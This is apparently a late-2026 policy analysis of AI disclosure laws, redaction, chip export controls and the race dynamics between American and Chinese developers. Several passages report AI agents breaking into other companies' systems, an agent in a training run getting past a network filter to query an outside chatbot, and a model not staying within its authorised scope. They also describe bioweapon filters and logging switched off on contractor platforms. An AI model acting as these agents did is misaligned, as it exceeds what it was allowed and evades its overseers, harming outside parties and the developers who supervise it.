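Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August, contained more that a competitor or a spy could use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) says the report revealed an unreleased model that scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the company's own capability index, which no outsider could have measured. A competitor would learn that Anthropic was further ahead than its products suggested, but not how it got there. This might make rivals hurry, which is a different danger from helping them build a model.

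The August report also described a security failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, and Anthropic conceded that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. Publishing this while the gap was open would have shown hostile intelligence services that they could get unfiltered access through a job with a vendor. Anthropic published it about four months after the gap closed. It said that it discloses such failures partly so that other developers check for the same gaps, but attackers can also use the disclosures to look for those gaps.

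These documents support the premise that disclosure does not give away the American lead, at least the part that comes from chips and methods. A Chinese laboratory can learn much more about how an American model answers by distilling it than by reading about it. Security details and unfixed flaws are more dangerous to publish, and the laws allow developers to withhold them.

### Redaction and confidential reports

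SB 53 lets a developer redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must publish a description of each redaction, but the description need not reveal the protected information.

This right covers only documents that the developer publishes. Martinez (2025) warns that reporting to the state could conflict with non-disclosure agreements, under which developers often use other companies' confidential information. Such conflicts should be rare, because SB 53 requires only a short description of an incident and a summary of each internal risk assessment.

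The act, as the California Legislature passed it, also limits what the state may do with these filings. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Before state officials pass an incident report to another agency, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. This requirement protects developers, but it also gives a cautious official a reason not to send a report to BIS.

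The European Code distinguishes more sharply between readers, giving full documents to the AI Office and summaries to the public. Illinois will do something similar through its auditors.

Some developers already show an outsider the unredacted text. Anthropic (2025) said it had redacted its trial risk report to remove text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text whose publication would not bring the public a comparable benefit. It showed the full report to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) found them justified on balance.

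METR (2026) again received an unredacted report from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.6. Its review of Anthropic's work on automated research drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). The public gets an independent opinion on this material without competitors seeing it. However, the arrangement depends on the developer's consent, so a company with something to hide can decline to invite a reviewer.

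### What redaction can hide

A company can redact a document to hide an embarrassment as well as to protect a trade secret. Hattingh, writing about the draft state bills in September 2025, gives the example of an efficient new safety test that a competitor could copy if it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully remove the whole description, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good. A developer can also claim a trade secret where the law would not recognise one, because nobody rules on the claim unless it reaches a court.

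SB 53 as enacted has no procedure for challenging a redaction. The developer must keep the unredacted text, which would help the attorney general in a lawsuit, but the act does not require the developer to hand it over for review. Hattingh proposes that developers submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could contest them after hearing from the developer. He would also bar trade-secret redactions of anything the public needs in order to understand a catastrophic risk.

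A limit on what AI companies can redact as trade secrets is easier to impose early. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could not freely publish pesticide data it had promised to keep confidential, because the promise had given Monsanto a reasonable expectation of secrecy. The Constitution protects trade secrets as property, so publishing them could require compensation. Hattingh fears that AI companies will acquire a similar expectation if the first laws let them redact every trade secret. A state could avoid much of the problem by reading the secrets without publishing them.

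Anthropic's August report shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a redaction. The company removed one incident completely, but it also published a review of the draft generated by Mythos 5. According to the review, the incident was among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave, and the company could have published an abstracted version. A review by the company's own model is weak evidence, but Anthropic called its criticisms fair. Readers cannot tell whether the missing incident would change their view of the risk.

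Members of Congress ran into a similar limit after Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three companies' systems. In a letter of 10 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), they complained that Anthropic had not released the logs. A later letter from the same office listed questions they thought the company had not fully answered, including whether there had been only three incidents.

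Anthropic (2026) explained that its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set in which the models also had internet access. The company found that set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside reviewer. Publishing the raw logs could have helped attackers and given competitors samples of the model's reasoning, which are useful for distillation. Preparing them for METR exposed the omission without making the logs public.

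### Confidential reports as a target

A government office that collects developers' secrets gives spies another target. In January 2024, hackers broke into an online tool run by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Chemical plants had used it to file vulnerability assessments and site security plans. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken data, but warned the plants that the hackers might have seen their files. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft traced to China got into the email account of the commerce secretary, whose department runs the chip controls.

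How much a thief would gain depends on what the office holds. California's office holds summaries and short incident reports. From these, a rival government could learn which developers were having trouble but not how to train a model. The European AI Office receives full model reports, so it is a more attractive target. The reports BIS proposed in 2024 would have described the security around every leading American model, so a single theft could have exposed all their developers.

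None of these offices needs the model weights, and anyone trying to steal a model would still do better to target the developer's own systems. An authority can also limit what could be stolen from it by reading the most sensitive material at the developer's premises. Illinois lets developers require this of auditors. However, the authority would then have fewer documents to consult in an emergency.

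### An argument from arms control

Political scientists have studied a similar problem between hostile states. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons when both would save money. The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. But a state could prove its good faith by admitting inspectors, so Coe and Vaynman ask why it refuses.

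"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" argues that monitoring under an arms control deal must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a large military advantage. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles, for example, also learns details that would help an attack on the base. A deal is impossible when no level of access meets both requirements.

Their model has one state that may arm and another that watches it. Leaving aside for a moment what monitoring exposes, the first state keeps to a deal if

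δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the two sides preserve by keeping the deal. G is how much better off the cheat would be once armed than after the deal collapsed, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight the state gives to the next period compared with this one. The left-hand side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain.

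With invented values of δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 2, G = 8 and k = 0.1, the deal holds only if τ is at least about 0.27. If spies and satellites detect 10% of attempts, the arming state has to admit inspectors to raise the detection rate. But what the inspectors learn may make attacking more profitable for the monitoring state than keeping the deal, in which case that state will break the deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods. Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s even though it had ended its weapons programmes, because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could count without inspectors. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could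 monitor on its own.

The argument applies best to AI disclosures about security. A detailed account of how a developer guards its weights would reassure the public more than a vague one, but it would also be more useful to a thief, who could read anything the developer published.

The comparison with a treaty fails because a treaty's inspector works for the rival, while a domestic regulator does not. A developer can show California's officials the full text and publish only a summary. The trade-off between transparency and security then returns only if the office leaks or the public does not trust it. A developer also has to comply with the law, whereas a state can leave a treaty. And SB 53 does not have to satisfy a Chinese inspector, because it was never meant to reassure China.

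Chip controls come closer to the original problem. Under the conditions on H200 sales, a rival government learns how a Chinese data centre is protected and whom it serves. Chinese officials could object to that even if no military user ever used the chips. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to restrain military uses of a technology without giving up its civilian ones. An inspector looking for military computing in a commercial data centre would see a great deal of ordinary business.

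### Do chip controls make developers more secretive?

A Chinese laboratory that announced it had trained a model on smuggled H100s would give BIS evidence against its supplier. Chip controls therefore give Chinese developers a reason to hide which chips they use, which leaves American officials knowing less about whether the controls work.

The record does not show that Chinese developers generally stopped disclosing how they trained their models after the chip controls, at least through 2025. Before the controls, the developers of GLM-130B reported that they had trained it in 2022 on 96 servers of eight A100s each for about two months. In December 2024 DeepSeek gave comparable detail for V3, including the number of H800s and the hours they ran. DeepSeek gave no training cost in its January 2025 paper on R1, but in the version that *Nature* published that September, it reported using 512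 H800s and acknowledged that it had also used A100s in preparatory work. Moonshot said in 2025 that it had used H800s to train Kimi K2, but not how many. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 that year gave the amount of training text but not the chips used.

The chips these companies named were ones they could have bought legally before the rules changed. Meituan's later claim was about domestic accelerators, which Beijing wants companies to use. None of these accounts mentions smuggled chips, which Epoch AI considers a large part of China's compute. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s, while Nvidia said its own review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s. The pattern supports the idea that the laboratories are concealing smuggled chips but doesn't prove it, since their accounts would look the same if they were honest and other companies held those chips.

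Commercial secrecy can explain why developers don't disclose their training compute, because American developers stopped disclosing theirs without facing any chip controls. OpenAI published the size and training compute of GPT-3 in 2020, and Google did the same for PaLM in 2022. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the architecture, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Google withheld the size of PaLM 2 two months later. Meta still published the training compute of its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but it was giving away the model's weights, so it had less to protect.

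Open weights also make training compute harder to hide. Engineers estimate it by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters the model uses for each token and the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, which gives

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing that total by the 2.66 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for this stage gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each H800, or 35% of its rated 16-bit speed. The figure is plausible, so the claimed hardware could have done the work. The check doesn't cover chips used for earlier experiments. Outsiders usually know neither number for a closed American model, so Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative. The public therefore has better evidence about the compute behind some leading Chinese models than about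 the compute behind their American competitors.

Ownership of the chips is harder to establish. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. It traced another 1.12 million to China but could not identify their owners. Concealment would produce such a gap, but 3.36 million chips elsewhere also lack a traced owner, and many of them probably belong to smaller companies that nobody has looked into. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A laboratory could therefore hide its chips by spreading them over many small sites, without publishing anything false.

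Chinese developers have had a commercial reason for openness. According to ChinaTalk, publishing weights and architectures won them trust and users abroad, while they kept their training data and training code private. Beijing's draft export controls could limit this openness, because they cover design details and training methods that a company has not yet published. American developers can now copy the methods that Chinese laboratories publish, and no American rule prevents this. They would lose that source of ideas if the Chinese controls stopped publication.

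## Would a lead from chip controls be spent on safety?

The ambitious case for combining the two measures depends on American developers using a lead over China to test each model for longer and fix the problems they find.

### The argument for a buffer

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, makes the argument most clearly. He wrote that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in democracies stopped, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them. He did think democracies could slow down slightly. By denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment, democracies would gain "a buffer that they can 'spend'" on building powerful AI more carefully while still finishing comfortably ahead. In a footnote, he said this would work for only a few years,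 because autocracies would then make their own chips.

A lead from chip controls would not by itself make companies careful. Amodei expected commercial competition to make it harder for AI companies to focus on the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, and he thought only legislation could solve that problem. In his plan, companies in democracies would compete under a common legal framework of industry standards and regulation. He considered transparency laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act the right place to start.

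Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, estimated that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in the most advanced capabilities if Washington acted against smuggling, rented computing abroad and distillation. It argued that a close race would make everyone less careful, because developers would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

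This explains why a narrow lead is dangerous, but not why companies with a wide lead would slow down. Anthropic's three recommendations in the paper are tighter chip controls, action against distillation and promotion of American AI abroad. None of them requires American developers to take more care. In the paper's favourable scenario for 2028, the lead is still growing, and Americans use it to strengthen their cyber defences, win foreign customers and speed up science. Developers who used the lead to be more cautious would let it shrink, or at least stop it from growing. The legal framework in Amodei's January essay was supposed to make them use it that way, but Anthropic doesn't call for one in the May paper.

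### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to work out how many precautions a leader can take and still win. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

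A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. Armstrong and colleagues state the result for this case without the algebra, which takes only a few steps. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ. If it doesn't try to overtake, the leader wins and the second team can expect s(1 − e). So it has no reason to overtake as long as

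s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |

Doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety level, which supports Amodei's argument, but the gain disappears if enmity doubles too. The lead is measured in the same units as safety, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of the performance a developer would give up by taking complete precautions, and nobody knows how to convert that into months.

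### What the model implies for chip controls

The gap that matters in the model is the one between the leader and its nearest rival. One can infer that chip controls alone may buy no extra care, because the nearest rival may be another American company. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to the Epoch AI figure in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

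In the original model, enmity is the same between every pair of teams. If it differs, the rival with the lowest ratio of Δ to e limits the leader's safety level, because the leader must keep every rival from overtaking. Suppose an American rival trails by 0.1 with an enmity of 0.2, which gives a ratio of 0.5, and a Chinese rival trails by 0.2 with an enmity of 0.8, which gives 0.25. The leader can then choose a safety level of at most 0.25 without being overtaken. If chip controls double the lead over the Chinese rival, that limit rises to 0.5. Extending that lead further would not raise the limit, because the American rival would overtake a leader that took more care. Only a rule that binds both American companies could raise it again. On these assumptions, Amodei was right in January to ask for a legal framework as well as chip controls.

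The model also suggests that controls could cancel their own gain by making China more hostile. The variable e is the enmity of the team that is behind, so here it measures how bad an American victory would look to Chinese leaders. Controls might raise e if those leaders concluded that the United States wanted the lead in order to dominate China. To cancel the gain entirely, enmity would have to rise by the same proportion as the lead. If the lead grew by half and enmity by a fifth, the leader could still take 25% more care. Enmity cannot exceed 1 in the model, so if relations are already bad and enmity is at 0.8, it can rise by only a quarter. Nobody has measured how much controls change either the lead or enmity.

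Results from other models differ on whether a larger lead helps at all. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, analyses when a state deploys a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. In its model, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits unless it catches up with the leader. But when enmity is high, a larger gap raises the overall risk, according to a summary in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). A hostile rival that is far behind but still capable might therefore deploy the technology before it is safe, and chip controls could produce such a rival.

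### What rivals know about each other

Disclosure laws could affect the race too, because competitors can learn from test results how capable a model is. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. For two teams with the maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows either's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything.

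When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, even two strong teams cut corners if they are close in capability. Public knowledge can still be safer when enmity is lower. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 42% with public knowledge and 56% with private.

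Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their version, a state that is ahead by d in performance wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. With a performance advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and more than 99% if m is 30. When m is very high, the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

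In a less decisive race, cutting corners improves a state's chances only slightly, so both states take more care. Public knowledge then becomes safer than private knowledge, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, and this benefit outweighs the harm from states that learn they are close. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous only when m is above 6.

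It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology builds on an existing one and developers know how effort turns into results. This describes AI fairly well, since adding compute has improved models predictably. The race would be even more decisive if models helped to build their successors, because a small lead would then grow. But Anthropic warned in May that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. A developer has less reason to take risks now if it can still catch up next year.

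These results suggest that chip controls might make disclosure safer if they produce a wide gap, because published capability results would then show the laggard that taking risks to catch up is unlikely to succeed. But publication could encourage two American companies that are nearly level to rush. The current state laws probably have only a small effect here, since competitors can test any model that is on sale.

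Overestimating a rival can also cause haste. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. An inflated estimate of Chinese AI could have the same effect, so anyone who wants American developers to slow down benefits from accurate public measurements of the lead.

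In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the outcome, and found that this makes the race more dangerous because each state shares the benefit of its precautions with its rival and so takes less care. This version fits AI better, since an AI model seven months behind the best can still do harm. Anthropic cites a finding that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. Chip controls may delay those laboratories, but don't make them do more safety testing.

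### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, a month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

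This change supports the claim that a developer without a lead takes less care. It also shows the limits of chip controls, because the competitor could be either OpenAI or DeepSeek. Anthropic could be two years ahead of every Chinese laboratory and still decide against pausing because OpenAI was close behind.

Both companies did slow some of their work that summer. In July, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into three companies' systems. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments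 for several weeks.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

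The companies reportedly paused because of failures in their own systems. Neither is reported to have said that it could pause because China was far behind, and competition with China did not prevent the pauses. Each company also paused while its closest American rival was nearly level with it, which the simple model would not predict. A developer whose agents attack other companies has its own reasons to stop, including lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers.

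The summer pauses were small, however. A two-week pause would use up about 7% of the seven-month lead even if Chinese developers lost no time. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. The pause in late September was broader and had no fixed end. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, a condition that doesn't mention competitors.

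### The September calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went well beyond the slight moderation of his January essay. He wanted developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without halting training, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about such dangers. He now believed that "an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

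Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. He noted that some agreements between companies would need government support because they are legally difficult. Antitrust law, for example, restricts competitors from agreeing to hold back products.

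Amodei accepted that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He therefore asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips and to stop smuggling and unauthorised distillation. He wanted the lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He made the same argument in January, but this version would spend much more of the lead on safety.

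According to Alberto, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, ETV Bharat, 2026). President Trump cited China as a reason not to slow down. He said the United States was ahead and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins".

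Without the president's support, the common legal framework was not established. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The state disclosure laws let each company set its own standards, so they don't stop a less careful developer from overtaking a careful one.

### Would domestic rules waste the lead?

Some opponents think the lead is too valuable to spend on safety. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump, and David Sacks has made a similar case against a federal regulator. Their worry about Amodei's plan is reasonable, because a seven-month lead would disappear if American developers made no progress for a year while China continued at its current pace.

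This objection is weak against disclosure rules but more serious for rules that delay work, such as mandatory testing before release. Even then, the loss may be smaller than it looks, because Chinese developers would probably slow down too. They learn much from American models through distillation, published ideas and training materials that become cheaper with time. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader.

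ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would lag by 13 to 14 months, about twice as long as now, if they could not learn from American models. The estimate relies on work by IFP, a think tank, which found that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. IFP calculates that this should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation erases about half of it. If American companies held new models for an extra six months before release, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of newer models to learn from, so the gap between American and Chinese developers might hardly change.

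A slowdown that restricts compute would use up more of the lead, but the same figures suggest that the loss would be limited. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so if each doubling of the compute ratio adds the same amount of time, each adds about 3.25 months. American developers who gave up half their compute would lose about that much of their lead, and chip controls that halved China's compute would restore it. This is a rough calculation from uncertain estimates, but it shows how chip controls could offset a domestic slowdown.

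Amodei's "extra year or two" is still longer than the present lead. Slowing down for that long would require either the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for or much slower Chinese progress once Chinese developers stopped getting answers and ideas from American models.

Delaying a release is the precaution that uses up the least of a company's lead, but it addresses only some of the danger. The company gains time to stop customers from misusing the model, yet it can keep using the model internally to build the next one. ChinaTalk accepts that such delays do not slow the growth of capabilities. Amodei's main fear is that AI will speed up its own development faster than people can control it. To reduce that risk, a company has to slow its internal work, which uses up more of the lead.

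### Do chip controls obstruct cooperation with China?

Other critics think that safety depends on an agreement between Washington and Beijing, and that chip controls make one less likely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how broad American concern about the misuse of AI narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to concern about China, and then led to the October 2022 controls. The Toda Peace Institute objects that Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons but neglects the lessons of the nuclear age about institutions. His coalition of democracies would deny chips to adversaries now and postpone universal participation.

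Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than shown, and he asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Some supporters of the controls share part of this concern. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about chips but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely.

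Beijing's response to the September essay fits the critics' account. In it, Amodei proposed coordinating with authoritarian governments while also asking Washington to deny China chips. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry dismissed the plan in those terms. The state-run Global Times called it an attempt to keep China out of global AI governance. Both had political reasons to attack an American executive's plan, so their statements are weak evidence of what China would accept in private.

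Anthropic disagrees with the critics and claims that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* gives that claim only partial support. In their model, a laggard can agree not to pursue a dangerous technology if the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, such a pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A lead can therefore help with bargaining, but a bigger lead is not always better, and the leader has to offer something. When Washington eased its H200 rule in January 2026, it obtained a tariff and protection for American chip supplies, but no commitment from China on AI safety.

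The strongest evidence against the critics is that the United States and China held talks while the controls were in force. They held their first official dialogue on AI in May 2024, after two rounds of chip restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 25 September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China confirmed the dialogue but used a plainer name for it.

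So controls do not rule out talks. But the September agreement only sets up a way to communicate, and neither government promised to limit or slow anything. A channel for incidents is useful even between enemies, as the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow was, because both sides want to avoid an accidental war. An agreement to slow development would require much more, because each side would have to show how much compute it has and what it uses it for, and a Chinese laboratory with smuggled chips has good reason to refuse.

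In July 2024, China halted nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. It could also suspend security talks over chips, though it has usually answered chip controls with restrictions on minerals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington has to "tread carefully" now that Beijing has such tools.

The November 2026 rule on rented computing strains the arrangement more than anything Washington had in place when the two sides agreed to talk. It closes a route that Chinese companies had used lawfully, and China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures. If Beijing retaliates only in trade and keeps the AI dialogue open, the critics' argument becomes much weaker. If it suspends the dialogue, chip controls will have deprived the United States of one of the few places where it can raise AI safety with China.

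## Could one scheme run both?

No American agency both licenses chip exports and enforces disclosure by AI developers. BIS decides which chips may leave the country, but it normally has no say when Nvidia sells chips to an American company for use at home. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department, tests models only if their developers agree. The binding disclosure duties come from California, New York and Illinois, and states can't license exports. Congress could put both powers into one federal law, but by early December 2026 it had passed no disclosure law for frontier developers, and none of the main bills before it combined disclosure with chip controls.

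### What the White House has done without Congress

In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state laws that he thought held back AI, although no federal law existed to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needed other ways to put pressure on states. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the order directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and by June the effort had stalled. New York finished its frontier law and Illinois passed one despite the order's threat to their funding.

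In March 2026 the White House instead asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws, meaning that federal law would displace state laws on the same subject. This was one of the seven priorities in its legislative framework, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order Trump signed on 2 June, created a voluntary process in which a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can help choose those partners. The order gives most of this work to the Treasury,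 the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It requires them only to consult Commerce, and it doesn't mention CAISI.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days later, Commerce used export law to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it a serious problem that Commerce used powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process, and says Congress should fix it.

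Disclosure under the June order goes to the government, not the public, and covers only cyber capabilities. Even the terms of the process were still confidential in September, when a group of advocates asked Trump to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI), which Trump signed on 29 September, covers more risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results. The accord creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing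 method, so two companies could both honour it and produce results that nobody can compare. None of the commitments concerns who buys Nvidia's chips.

Reporting may become mandatory. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with recommendations due in 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Its charter includes considering whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches and hacking incidents to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton cited a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*). Whatever the force recommends, a lasting duty to report would probably still need a law.

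### The federal disclosure bill

Congress has twice refused to override state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add a ban to that year's defence bill also failed. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counts the Great American AI Act as the third attempt to override state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page draft in June 2026. It offered federal duties in exchange for the override.

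DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft took much of its text from the California, New York and Illinois laws. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were at risk. But the draft was much tougher on enforcement. Private organisations certified by CAISI would audit each developer every six months, while Illinois requires only one audit a year. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would get a permanent basis in law and $300 million over three years.

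In return, for three years states would lose the power to regulate how developers build models, though not how people use them. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that preemption could take effect at once, while the methods for testing models and the supply of certified assessors would take years to build. The state laws could be gone before the federal system worked, and the federal duties would expire after three years.

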